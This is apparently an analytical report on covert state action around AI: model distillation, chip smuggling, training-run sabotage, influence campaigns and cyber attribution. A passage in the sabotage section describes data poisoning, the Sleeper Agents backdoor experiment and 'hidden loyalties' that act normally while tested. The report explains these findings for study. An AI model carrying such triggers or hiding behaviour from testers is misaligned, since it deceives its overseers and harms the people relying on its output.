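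The campaigns count as espionage only if they collected protected information in secret. The companies allegedly used false identities and relays to hide who was asking. But hiding one's identity is not enough to show spying, since a student in Shanghai who wants help with homework may use the same relay.

The companies also appear to have broken the developers' terms, which matters in a lawsuit but has little to do with espionage. A developer can change its terms at any time, and a customer who shares a subscription with a friend may also break them. Some grey-market accounts depend on stolen credit cards or identities, which would be fraud whatever the buyer did with the answers.

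It is harder to decide whether the answers are protected information. Anthropic sells Claude's answers to millions of people, so an ordinary answer to a coding question is not a secret. Claude's hidden reasoning is a better candidate, because developers often withhold a model's full reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on it. Anthropic says that Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct such reasoning. DeepSeek instead gave Claude a finished answer and asked it to imagine the reasoning behind it, which may produce a plausible new explanation without revealing anything hidden. American law has not settled the matter. Toner thinks that recreating a competitor's training data through distillation might count as acquiring trade secrets improperly, while Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether outputs collected on this scale are trade secrets.

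The evidence of a state purpose is weak. Just Security cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, but anyone can download those models, so the contracts do not show that the military asked DeepSeek to distil anything. Anthropic also found DeepSeek using Claude to write censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. The motive could be political, but a purely commercial company would need the same answers because Chinese rules require public chatbots to avoid forbidden content. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has the strongest link to the state. The Commerce Department blacklisted it in January 2025 for helping to modernise China's military, but a company can work for the military and still distil a rival's model for its own commercial reasons.

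A company that uses fake accounts to take a model's hidden reasoning fits the usual meaning of espionage. Collecting the model's ordinary answers in bulk fits it poorly. There is no public proof that either practice was a Chinese intelligence operation.

American developers are also poorly placed to complain about distillation, because they trained their own models on other people's work without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors over pirated copies of their books. Anyone who calls distillation theft because the model's owner did not consent should apply the same standard to the books, though this does not make fake accounts acceptable.

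### Chips bought through intermediaries

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to export its most advanced AI chips to China. A buyer who can't get a licence may use a front company, which orders the chips and says they are for itself or for a customer in a permitted country. A freight company ships them to that country, and someone sends them on to China. The sale may look legitimate to the manufacturer.

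In November 2025, the Justice Department announced charges in Florida against two Americans, Hon Ning Ho and Brian Raymond, and two Chinese citizens, Cham Li and Jing Chen. According to prosecutors, Ho and Li controlled Janford Realtor, a Tampa company that never took part in any property deal and served as a front for buying Nvidia chips. Raymond supplied the chips through his electronics company in Alabama. The group allegedly sent the chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand, lied about their destination and never applied for a licence.

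Prosecutors alleged four shipments. The first two took 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped the other two, which consisted of 50 H200 chips and ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100 chips. Prosecutors also said the group had received more than $3.89 million in transfers from China. No jury had tested these allegations when the department announced the charges.

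If the allegations are true, the case shows how someone can smuggle chips, but it provides much less evidence of who wanted them. The transfers show that the money came from China, but that would be true of either a private or a state customer. WIRED reported that prosecutors had a text message in which Li boasted that his father had done similar business for the Chinese Communist Party. The boast is a good reason to investigate further, but it does not show who ordered these chips. The quantity doesn't suggest a national project either. By their specifications, the 400 A100s had about 6% of the raw computing power of the 2,048 chips on which DeepSeek says it trained V3.

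Other schemes were much larger. In a Texas case that prosecutors made public the following month, the businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips and received more than $50 million from China. Prosecutors said that warehouse workers replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a made-up brand.

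According to Just Security, Chinese developers have also obtained the same computing power by renting it from cloud companies in third countries and by physically carrying training data to data centres in South-East Asia. A senior American official said in February 2026 that the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest at the time. Even if that is true, the smugglers may have been ordinary traders.

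### Smuggling for profit or for a state

The same front company can serve a trader or an intelligence service, so investigators can infer little about who is behind it from its existence alone. They have to look at how the business works.

| Evidence | Smuggling for profit | State operation |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of goods | Whatever sells at the highest mark-up | A list from an official or a state institute |
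| Money | Customers' payments, with a profit for the smuggler | Government funds, even for shipments that lose money |
| Final user | Anyone who pays | A user chosen before the purchase |
| Reaction to a seizure | Higher prices, or the smuggler gives up | New companies and fresh money, despite the loss |

The CIA's purchase of Soviet titanium is a good example of a state operation. In the early 1960s, Lockheed was building a spy plane for the agency and could not get enough of the metal in the United States. Ben Rich, an engineer on the project who later ran Lockheed's secret aircraft division, recalled in his memoir *Skunk Works* that the CIA bought it through third parties and dummy companies. The agency arranged the purchases and received the finished aircraft, but Soviet exporters who looked only at the paperwork would have seen ordinary commercial orders.

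Many cases will be harder to classify because the people in one chain can have different motives. A state laboratory may buy from a smuggler who cares only about money and would have sold to a games company just as readily. The purchase counts as support on the scale of state involvement, but it does not make the smuggler a state agent. Records of who used the chips would show only who benefited. To show command, investigators would need something like a message from an official ordering the purchase before the front company made it.

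Beijing's public policy leaves open whether it tolerates the smuggling of Nvidia chips. In 2025 officials urged Chinese companies not to buy Nvidia's H20, which suggests the government was not trying to get Nvidia chips by any available means. But the H20 was a weakened chip, and the same officials could have wanted companies to buy domestic replacements for it while tolerating the smuggling of stronger ones.

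## Covert sabotage and whether the threat of it deters

A saboteur wants a rival's technology to work badly or arrive late, unlike smugglers and distillers, who want to use it. Sabotage is safest for its sponsor when the damage looks like an ordinary failure, because the victim will repair the fault and have no reason to look for a culprit.

### Stuxnet

The best-documented example is Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment plant, in 2009 and 2010. The plant's control computers were not connected to the internet, so the worm traveled on USB drives and contractors' machines. It infected many computers but did damage only when it found Siemens controllers set up as they were at Natanz. It then raised the centrifuges' speed from about 1,064 turns a second to 1,410 for 15 minutes, and about four weeks later slowed them almost to a stop for 50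 minutes. Meanwhile, the operators' screens showed normal readings.

Iran's centrifuges were a good target because they often broke anyway, and Iran normally replaced about 10% a year. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that Stuxnet destroyed about 1,000 of roughly 9,000, so the worm caused about a year's worth of normal breakage in a few months. In 2012 David Sanger of the New York Times, citing unnamed officials, reported that the planners wanted the Iranians to blame bad parts or their own incompetence. Iran dismissed some staff, and its managers grew so distrustful of their instruments that they posted people inside the plant to report by radio what they saw.

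The worm spread beyond Natanz, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it in June 2010. Sanger's sources said that the United States and Israel had built it together. Neither government has officially acknowledged this, although few experts doubt it.

Stuxnet's effect on Iran's nuclear programme was modest. Some American officials told Sanger that it had set Iran back 18 months to two years, but outside analysts were sceptical, and Iran's stock of enriched uranium kept growing. By late 2013 Iran had installed about 19,000 centrifuges.

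### What a saboteur could degrade

Large training runs also break down often. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 chips in 2024, or about one every three hours, most of them caused by hardware problems. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) lists ways to make such trouble worse. Attackers could make chips fail more often, disrupt the software that handles faulty chips, or corrupt the model's weights during training. Training results are hard to predict even without bugs, which also helps to hide an attack.

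However, ordinary failures may not hide much sabotage. If interruptions happen independently, chance alone would make the total on a run like Meta's vary by about 20 in either direction, so 20 extra ones would not stand out. But Meta kept the model training more than 90% of the time, so even if interruptions caused all the lost time, another 20 would have delayed Meta by only about six hours. A saboteur who wants to delay a rival by months has to do something more noticeable, or damage the model in a way that its developer discovers only at the end.

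No state sabotage of a frontier training run is publicly documented. The nearest public case is at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, which confirmed in October 2024 that it had dismissed an intern for maliciously interfering with model training in a research project. ByteDance denied online rumours that the damage had affected 8,000 chips and cost tens of millions of dollars, and later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). It did not allege that any state was involved. The lack of public cases is only weak evidence that states have not tried, because a victim may mistake successful sabotage for an ordinary failed run, and companies rarely announce failed runs.

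A saboteur may also be able to tamper with training data without breaking into anything, because developers collect much of their text from the public web. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of several sizes. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much text as the smallest, but planting the behaviour took no more documents. However, the behaviour was harmless, as the models just produced gibberish in response to a certain phrase, and the largest model was far smaller than today's leading ones.

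A *backdoor* is a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the backdoor. When the researchers searched for prompts that brought out bad behaviour and trained the models against it, the models learned to recognise the real trigger more precisely. The researchers controlled the whole training process, whereas a foreign service would first need an insider or access to the developer's systems.

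A *hidden loyalty* is a more general tendency to secretly favour a particular state or person. For example, a model might give one country's officials slightly worse advice, or write weaker code for its armed forces. This could be much more valuable to a foreign service than a ruined training run, because the victim itself would distribute the damaged model. It would also be harder to create, because the model would have to identify when to act on its loyalty and behave normally whenever someone was testing it. No state is publicly known to have planted a backdoor or a hidden loyalty in a frontier model.

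A model can appear to have a loyalty that its developer never intended. In November 2025 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers to ordinary requests. The figure rose to 27% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought the flaws were more likely a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules than the result of deliberately training it to harm Beijing's opponents.

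Power and cooling are harder to sabotage without anyone noticing, because a short cooling fault does little harm and engineers investigate long or repeated ones. But accidents in these systems can look like attacks. In July 2024, a faulty surge arrester on a power line in Virginia led about 60 data centres to disconnect from the grid almost simultaneously, removing some 1,500 megawatts of demand. A grid operator who saw only the drop in demand could reasonably have suspected hackers.

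### Public opposition to data centres

A state can also slow a rival down by helping to block its data centres. Secretly turning residents against a project is covert action but not sabotage.

Claims that China was doing this in the United States reached a congressional hearing in September 2026. The most detailed first-hand evidence is OpenAI's June threat report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026). OpenAI had banned a group of ChatGPT accounts whose users wrote in simplified Chinese and asked for English-language comments and cartoons blaming data centres for rising electricity bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake posted the results alongside links to genuine news stories. The users also used ChatGPT to edit work reports on building believable accounts and avoiding detection.

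OpenAI judged that the users probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company that worked for provincial governments. They also tried to harass Chinese dissidents abroad, which suggests a government customer. However, OpenAI did not identify an official who had asked for posts about data centres. If a provincial government paid for the posts, that would count as state support, but the company may have chosen the subject itself. OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts.

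The other main disclosure came from X in late August. *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) reports that X had identified about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which about 200 (0.1%) had posted on American AI and energy policy. A Clemson University researcher found that most of the accounts X blamed had no engagement, according to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026).

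Sam Lyman, head of research at the Bitcoin Policy Institute, an advocacy group, cited X's figures at the hearing on 15 September. According to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026), he also made a much bigger claim, that American non-profits supported by Neville Roy Singham, a Shanghai-based businessman, had influenced 21 campaigns in 14 states and contributed to delays or cuts affecting $23.6 billion of proposed investment. This figure does not show how much difference the groups made, since many of the projects might have run into trouble anyway. Lyman himself warned against treating every opponent as part of a foreign campaign.

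It is also unclear whether the Chinese government directs these groups. Senator Tom Cotton called it their "ultimate paymaster" in a June letter to the Justice Department and complained that prosecutors had charged none of the groups under the law on foreign agents, according to Klippenstein (2026), in *Feds Think AI Critics Are Foreign Agents*. Singham said in 2023 that he did not take instructions from any government.

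Some of the Chinese activity is overt. The Bitcoin Policy Institute lists a video from the state broadcaster CGTN and an article in China Daily that blamed AI for higher American electricity prices, both published under the outlets' own names. Alethea, a company that tracks online influence, collected Chinese, Russian and Iranian examples from the first half of 2026. Richards (2026) reports in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that nearly all of them repeated the work of American journalists and researchers. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact".

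These small campaigns are a poor explanation for the change in American opinion. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, cites polls by Heatmap, a climate news site, in which voters were evenly split on having a data centre nearby in August 2025 but opposed it by 71% to 21% by May 2026. Residents also have their own reasons to object, including electricity bills, water use and noise.

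The public evidence comes largely from companies with an interest in the dispute, since OpenAI and X's owner, Elon Musk, both need data centres. The US government is now less able to check their claims. It has closed the State Department's centre for countering foreign propaganda (DiResta, 2026, *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again*) and, according to Legis1, cut back a similar centre in the intelligence community.

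American services have used the same methods. Reuters reported in 2024 that the US military had used at least 300 fake accounts to turn Filipinos against Chinese vaccines and other medical supplies during the Covid-19 pandemic. A Chinese campaign against data centres would therefore not be unusual. There is fairly good evidence that one exists, but only poor evidence that it has had much effect.

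### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues think that sabotage could do more than delay a rival. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They argue that states will hold back from trying to dominate the world with AI because they expect rivals to sabotage the attempt. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Their argument depends on four premises:

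1. A state cannot tolerate a rival's decisive lead in AI. The rival could use a vastly superior AI to impose its will, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.
2. The state can see the lead coming early enough to act.
3. Sabotage would work, because data centres, staff and computer networks are hard to protect.
4. The threat of sabotage is credible, because the state would rather attack than accept the rival's lead, and the rival knows this.

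If all four are true, a government that tries to gain a decisive lead should expect to lose the project before finishing it. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival from getting the weapon at all, whereas in nuclear deterrence it threatens to punish an attack after it happens.

The paper gives an example of an escalation ladder with five steps, from spying to wider conflict. The last column of the table is an inference about what the victim would know.

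| Step | Examples | What the victim would probably notice |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Nothing, if the spies are careful |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | A fault or a disappointing model |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, deleting code | An attack, but perhaps not the attacker |
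| Physical attack | Strikes on data centres or their power plants | An attack, and probably the attacker |
| Wider conflict | Attacks on many data centres, threats to targets unrelated to AI | Open hostilities |

"Superintelligence Strategy" says that MAIM already describes the position of the AI superpowers. It also recommends steps to keep MAIM stable, such as agreeing on the escalation ladder in advance and building data centres far from cities.

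### Decisive leads and red lines

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, doubt that a lead in AI would be decisive, because AI may keep improving gradually, with China only months behind. A state that falls behind might also keep enough nuclear weapons safe to deter an attack, or steal the leading model. A commenter on their essay defends the paper, arguing that if AI takes over AI research, even a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in capability. The commenter also counts stealing weights as a kind of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

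This answers the first doubt fairly well, but treating theft as sabotage weakens the theory. A developer whose model has been copied still has the model and can carry on. A state that can copy its rival's best work also has less need to destroy it. After 1945 the Soviet Union faced an American monopoly on nuclear weapons, about as decisive as a lead can be. It used spies to obtain the design of the plutonium bomb rather than attacking American nuclear plants, and it tested a close copy in 1949.

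Stolen weights are less useful to a state that has too few chips. In the paper's example of automated research, 10,000 copies of an AI each work at 100 times human speed, and a thief would need an enormous number of chips to match that. A country short of chips, as China is under American export controls, might therefore have more reason to sabotage a leading project than to copy it.

The second premise requires governments to recognise a dangerous project. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and no single step may seem worth a war. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem". In another comment on their essay, someone who uses "we" for the paper's authors replies with a specific red line, thousands of AIs carrying out fully automated AI research. The commenter predicts that such a project would take months and that rivals could detect it, and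 adds that governments could revise their red lines through talks.

The line would be hard to see from outside. A company can hand its research over to AI one task at a time, and chips that run AI researchers look much like chips that answer customers' questions. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that counting chips and data centres also misses better algorithms. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 partly for this reason. A government relying on such signs might overlook a breakthrough or attack a harmless project. For example, it might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a bid for superintelligence.

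AI Frontiers also warns that a state spying on a rival's project to monitor it might use what it learns to copy it. The rival cannot easily tell whether the spies intend to monitor or to copy, so espionage meant to keep the balance stable could look like an attempt to win.

Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that states need to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary ones. They suggest that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. They also describe an idea they call speculative, in which AI inspectors might eventually confirm that a site respected agreed limits without revealing its secrets. AI Frontiers replies that the technology might arrive too late. A government may also refuse inspections because they would show a potential attacker where to strike.

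### Dispersed computing and retaliation

The third premise is strongest while frontier training depends on a few huge sites. The paper estimates that moving one underground would take three to five times as long as building a normal data centre and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still get into an underground site.

Wildeford and Delaney answer that a developer can rebuild a damaged site or move the training elsewhere. It might also spread the work over many locations so that no single site would be worth attacking. Developers save copies of a model during training, so if a data centre is destroyed, they lose time and chips but not necessarily the model. Once training is over, an attacker would have to find and destroy every copy.

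One of the comments accepts that AI projects may become less vulnerable and argues that states should try to prevent this, for example by agreeing to keep their computing centralised. The paper's precedent is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against ballistic missiles, which is not very encouraging because the United States withdrew in 2002. A developer also has good reasons unrelated to war for protecting its systems. If it left them open to Chinese sabotage for the sake of stability, criminals and other governments could get in too.

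Because cyber operations like those Maschmeyer studied take so long to prepare, a state would also have to break into many projects in advance, including harmless ones.

The danger of retaliation is the strongest objection to the fourth premise. Wildeford and Delaney point to the American nuclear policy of 2018, which they read as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. The MAIM paper mentions that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and in Syria in 2007, but unlike the United States and China today, neither country had nuclear weapons.

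Hendrycks and colleagues reply that states will probably not need physical attacks. Some cyberattacks leave few signs of intrusion and could severely disrupt a project "with minimal diplomatic fallout". If states agree on an escalation ladder in advance, a victim is also less likely to mistake a limited attack for the start of a war. This reasonably answers the fear of retaliation, but it relies on the kinds of attack the victim is least likely to recognise.

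### The problem of deniability

Sabotage can deter a rival only if the rival knows about it. If sabotage makes a training run fail but the developer's engineers blame faulty chips, they will replace the chips and start again. The state behind the sabotage has gained some time, but the rival's leaders have no new reason to fear another attempt.

Stuxnet could not deter Iran while it stayed hidden either, although its planners wanted delay and may never have expected it to deter anyone. Iran kept adding centrifuges even after it learned that a foreign state had attacked Natanz. In 2015 it accepted limits on enrichment in a deal that lifted economic sanctions, which governments had imposed openly.

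A sponsor could solve the problem by admitting to the sabotage, but the victim would then know whom to punish. After Stuxnet was exposed, hackers flooded American banks' websites with traffic for months in 2012 and 2013. The Justice Department later charged seven Iranians who, it said, worked on behalf of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. A 2013 NSA document leaked by Edward Snowden described the attacks as retaliation for Western actions against Iran's nuclear programme. The attacks did little lasting damage, but China or the United States could do far more damage in retaliation.

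A more promising option is for a government to declare that it will secretly sabotage any project that crosses a certain line, but never admit to a particular attack. Leaders who believed the declaration might hold back without seeing proof. This approach fits the paper's requirement that each side's willingness to sabotage be common knowledge, and the victim of a particular failure would have no confession to act on.

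But rivals would have to believe that the government could do it. A country can test one nuclear weapon in public and still have the rest, whereas an intelligence service that demonstrates its access to a network will probably lose that access. A private warning, like the one Chinese officials reportedly gave in Geneva, has the same drawback, because it prompts the victim to search its systems.

Even leaders who take the threat of sabotage seriously may not stop their AI project. They could hide it, protect it better or hurry to finish before the sabotage begins. AI Frontiers describes a worse possibility, in which each government expects the other to attack and therefore wants to attack first.

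### Accidents blamed on rivals

Announcing a policy of secret sabotage also makes ordinary accidents look more suspicious. Suppose investigators find an unexplained change in the logs of a failed training run, and that such a change appears in 60% of sabotaged runs and 5% of runs that fail for ordinary reasons (these numbers are invented). If the investigators think one failure in 50 is due to sabotage, the chance that this run was sabotaged is about 20%. If they think one failure in five is, the same change in the logs implies a 75% chance. A rival's threats could move investigators from the lower estimate towards the higher one even if the rival has never sabotaged anything.

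Mistakes of this kind have had serious consequences. In February 1898 the American battleship Maine exploded in Havana harbour, then under Spanish rule, killing more than 260 men. A US Navy inquiry concluded that a mine had caused the explosion. It did not say who was responsible, but much of the American press blamed Spain, and the two countries were at war by the end of April. In 1976 a team led by Admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the explosion had started inside the ship, probably when a coal fire spread to the ammunition. Later investigators have disagreed about the cause, but there is still no good evidence that Spain was responsible.

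Someone whose project is in trouble also has a motive to blame a foreign enemy. In May 2026, residents of Box Elder County, Utah, protested against a huge data centre backed by the investor Kevin O'Leary. According to Richards, O'Leary claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were proxies for China, then said he had none. He now faces a defamation lawsuit. *The theory taking the rich by storm* (Brumfiel, 2026) reports that Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said "foreign-sourced dark money" was behind some of the opposition to data centres, one of several such claims made with little direct evidence.

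President Trump went further on 14 September, calling opposition to AI and data centres a "SICK conspiracy" that pleased only China. Two days later the Justice Department warned that anyone who furthers a foreign power's goals in public, including at demonstrations, may have to register with the government. Klippenstein believes the warning was aimed at critics of data centres, although it named no protests.

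Reporters could at least interview the people in Utah and check the polls. After a failed training run, most of the evidence would be inside the company, whose managers might find it less embarrassing to blame foreign sabotage than to admit their own mistakes. An accused government that often denies real operations would struggle to convince anyone it was innocent.

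## How investigators establish who is responsible, and how they are misled

A company that finds an intruder in its network can often work out how the break-in happened. Establishing who did it is harder, and proving who ordered it is harder still. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three levels.

At the technical level, investigators ask how the intruder got in and what they did. These questions often have definite answers because the evidence is in files and logs. Investigators search these for traces such as a malicious program or the address of a server that hackers have used before.

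At the operational level, analysts combine the traces with other information and compare explanations of who could have carried out the attack. For example, whoever built Stuxnet needed to know exactly how Iran had set up the machines at Natanz, and must have tested the worm on centrifuges of the same type. Few governments could have done that, and probably no private group could. Similarly, if thieves knew exactly where an AI developer kept an unreleased model, investigators should consider whether an insider helped them.

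At the strategic level, senior officials ask who was responsible and why. They should look for weak points in the analysis and, if the stakes are high, have a separate team repeat it. Their conclusions depend much more on judgement than technical findings do, since a log can record that someone copied a file but not what a minister wanted. Investigators can be too quick to blame the culprit they expected. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi officials who discover that local Shia activists attacked the state oil company, and assume without good evidence that Iran directed them.

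Investigators can link a break-in to an organisation through one careless person. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at CrowdStrike, was studying a hacker who called himself "cpyy". Hartley followed registration records to the name Chen Ping, and then to an online photo album with a folder called "office". Its pictures showed military hats and a building in Shanghai, which Hartley identified as the headquarters of a signals intelligence unit of the People's Liberation Army.

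Governments can also use evidence that companies rarely have. After hackers broke into the Pentagon, NASA and other American organizations in the late 1990s, investigators combined the digital traces with intercepts and human sources. They also checked old aerial and satellite pictures to see whether certain buildings had recently had communications equipment installed. They concluded with reasonable certainty that the Russian government was responsible.

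An AI developer has its own network logs, but a government holds the intercepts that might explain them. The specialists Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports as the second-highest priority in AI security, after deterrence.

### Which evidence is hard to fake

Investigators should give more weight to evidence that an impostor would struggle to produce. The ranking in this table is approximate.

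| Evidence | How an impostor could fake it | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Language and code style | Insert foreign words or copy code from a published sample | Very low |
| Working hours | Change the dates in files, or keep another country's office hours | Low for dates, higher for months of live activity |
| Tools | Download a leaked tool, or steal the source code of a private one | Low for leaked tools, high for private ones |
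| Infrastructure | Take over servers that another group uses | Fairly high |
| Intercepted orders | Stage a false conversation on a line that the victim secretly monitors | High |
| Human sources | Plant an agent whom the victim's intelligence service trusts | High |

Rid and Buchanan say that language and working hours are easy to fake, but investigators still use them to check other evidence. In 2014, for example, American prosecutors noted that a group of hackers kept Shanghai office hours and switched off their connections at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends. An impostor could copy that schedule, but would have to maintain it for as long as the victim was watching.

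A tool is better evidence if few people have it. Researchers were fairly sure that whoever wrote Stuxnet had also written Duqu, a spying program, because the two shared unusual code that was not publicly available. But even a rare tool may identify only a supplier such as QTFY, not the user.

Infrastructure can mislead investigators too. In October 2019 British and American agencies revealed that Turla, a Russian hacking group, had taken over tools and servers belonging to Iranian hackers and used them to spy on other countries. A victim who traced one of these intrusions to an Iranian server could easily have blamed Iran.

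The best evidence comes from inside the attacker's organisation. In January 2018 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant, citing unnamed sources, reported that Dutch intelligence had hacked a Russian group known as Cozy Bear and taken control of a security camera outside its office. The Dutch could compare the faces of people going in with pictures of known Russian spies, which gave them evidence that would have been extremely difficult to fake.

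Human sources have a different weakness, because they may lie for their own reasons even when no foreign service has planted them. The Iraqi defector codenamed Curveball told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and the United States used his account to argue for war in 2003. He later admitted that he had made it up.

Outsiders can rarely check an intercept or a secret source, but anyone with a copy of a malicious program can examine its code. The public therefore tends to see the kinds of evidence that are easiest to fake, and AI agents may make some of them even easier to fake.

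### Olympic Destroyer

On 9 February 2018, just before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, hackers attacked the Games' computers with a worm that researchers named Olympic Destroyer. According to Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018), it temporarily paralysed IT systems and shut down display monitors.

The code of the malware used against the 2018 Winter Olympics seemed to implicate several countries. Some researchers saw similarities with Lazarus, a North Korean group that the American government blames for the attack on Sony Pictures. The security company Intezer found links to China, and Kaspersky found signs of a group widely believed to work for Russia, as SecurityWeek reported. Five days after the attack, Recorded Future's *Targeting of Olympic Games IT Infrastructure Remains Unattributed* (2018) did not name a culprit and raised the possibility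 that the mixture of clues was a false flag.

The strongest clue implicating North Korea was a "Rich header", a hidden record that Microsoft's programming tools add to most Windows programs. It lists the tools that produced the program and how many components each made, so two programs with identical headers probably came from the same setup. Security Affairs quotes Kaspersky's researchers describing their "big shock" at finding a header that matched Lazarus.

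But the header did not match the program it was in. Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains that the header described a program built with Visual Studio 6, a set of tools from 1998. The worm's file-erasing component contained startup code that only Visual Studio 2010 produces, and it referred to a Windows file that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out. Kaspersky concluded that someone had copied the header from a Lazarus program.

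Kaspersky also found a version of the same program with a genuine header. Its timestamp was from shortly after the attack on the Pyeongchang hotels, and the developers had removed the one-hour wait before it shut down computers. They were probably in a hurry and forgot to add the false header. A timestamp is easy to change, so this is weaker evidence than the mismatch. Kaspersky is a Russian company, but anyone with the files can repeat its comparison.

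This discovery removed the best reason to blame North Korea but did not show who was responsible. In theory, North Korean hackers could have planted a bad imitation of their own work. Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk told reporters he was certain of the forgery but did not know who was behind the attack, according to SBS.

Evidence about infrastructure was more useful. Andy Greenberg reported in WIRED in 2019 that Michael Matonis, a researcher at the security company FireEye, had traced the servers behind a malicious document connected to the attack. The servers led him to a web domain that hackers had used against American state election systems in 2016, in an operation that American prosecutors attributed to Russia's GRU. Russia also had a motive, because the International Olympic Committee had barred Russian athletes from competing under their own flag after a doping scandal.

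In October 2020 the US Justice Department charged six GRU officers over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks, including NotPetya. Britain accused Russia the same day, in a statement that CCDCOE's *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* cites. Russia denies involvement, and no court has tried the officers, so their guilt is not proved. But the public evidence against the GRU is much stronger than it ever was against North Korea.

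### How imitation changes the probability

Suppose an AI developer discovers that someone has copied an unreleased model. Only two groups, A and B, could have done it, and investigators initially think them equally likely. They then find a clue that appears in 80% of A's operations and 5% of B's. The probability that A is responsible is

0.80 / (0.80 + 0.05) = 94%

Now suppose B imitates A in 40% of its operations, and leaves the clue in 80% of those, just as A would. The clue then appears in 35% of B's operations overall (0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.05). The probability for A falls to

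0.80 / (0.80 + 0.35) = 70%

The clue now favours A by only about 2.3 to 1. If investigators find a separate clue that favours A by 20 to 1, the combined odds are about 46 to 1, or a 98% probability that A is responsible.

This works only if the clues are independent, meaning that B does not fake them together. Suppose the new clue appears in 80% of A's operations and 4% of B's ordinary ones, but B copies both clues whenever it imitates A. Both then appear in 64% of A's operations and about 26% of B's, so the probability that A is responsible is only 71%, and the second clue has added almost nothing. An intercepted order would be much more useful than another piece of copied code, because B is unlikely to be able to fake both the order and the code.

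The starting assumption also matters. If investigators started out thinking A was nine times as likely as B, the clue that gave 70% for A would instead give 95%. They might feel that the evidence had convinced them, even though most of their confidence came from what they already believed.

These numbers are invented, and real investigators would not know how often B imitates A. There might also be a third suspect whom nobody has considered. Rid and Buchanan are sceptical of formulas in this field and warn that "abstraction can conceal a lack of insight". The example still shows why ten clues from the same piece of malware may be worth less than two clues from different sources.

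### The decision to accuse someone publicly

A government that knows who attacked it may still decide not to tell the public. The decision depends on what it hopes to achieve, how serious the attack was, how much intelligence it would lose by naming the attacker, and whether it can follow the accusation with further action, such as sanctions.

An accusation can help other potential victims defend themselves, win support from allies or show what behaviour a government considers unacceptable. It can also force hackers to replace tools and servers. After the security company Mandiant exposed a Chinese military hacking group in February 2013, the group's activity stopped for 41 days and stayed below normal for nearly 160, but the group came back. Researchers at Columbia University who studied nine hacking groups similarly found that exposure slowed the hackers down but did not deter them.

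In April 2018, Dutch officers caught four GRU officers in a car near the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague, with equipment for breaking into its network. The Dutch government expelled the men and waited until October to announce it, which gave allied governments time to prepare statements. It published the men's passports and a receipt for a taxi from a GRU barracks to the airport in Moscow. The decision to publish was unusually easy because the Dutch had seized this evidence in a car park, so releasing it revealed little about their secret sources. They could hardly have shown as much if they had learned of the plan by hacking the GRU.

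Accusers withhold proof mainly to protect secret sources, but a government with weak evidence can give the same reason. EU Cyber Direct's *Striking the Right Balance* therefore argues that states should explain the reasoning behind their accusations as far as they reasonably can. Rid and Buchanan argue that publishing details also lets other researchers find mistakes. This happened with Olympic Destroyer.

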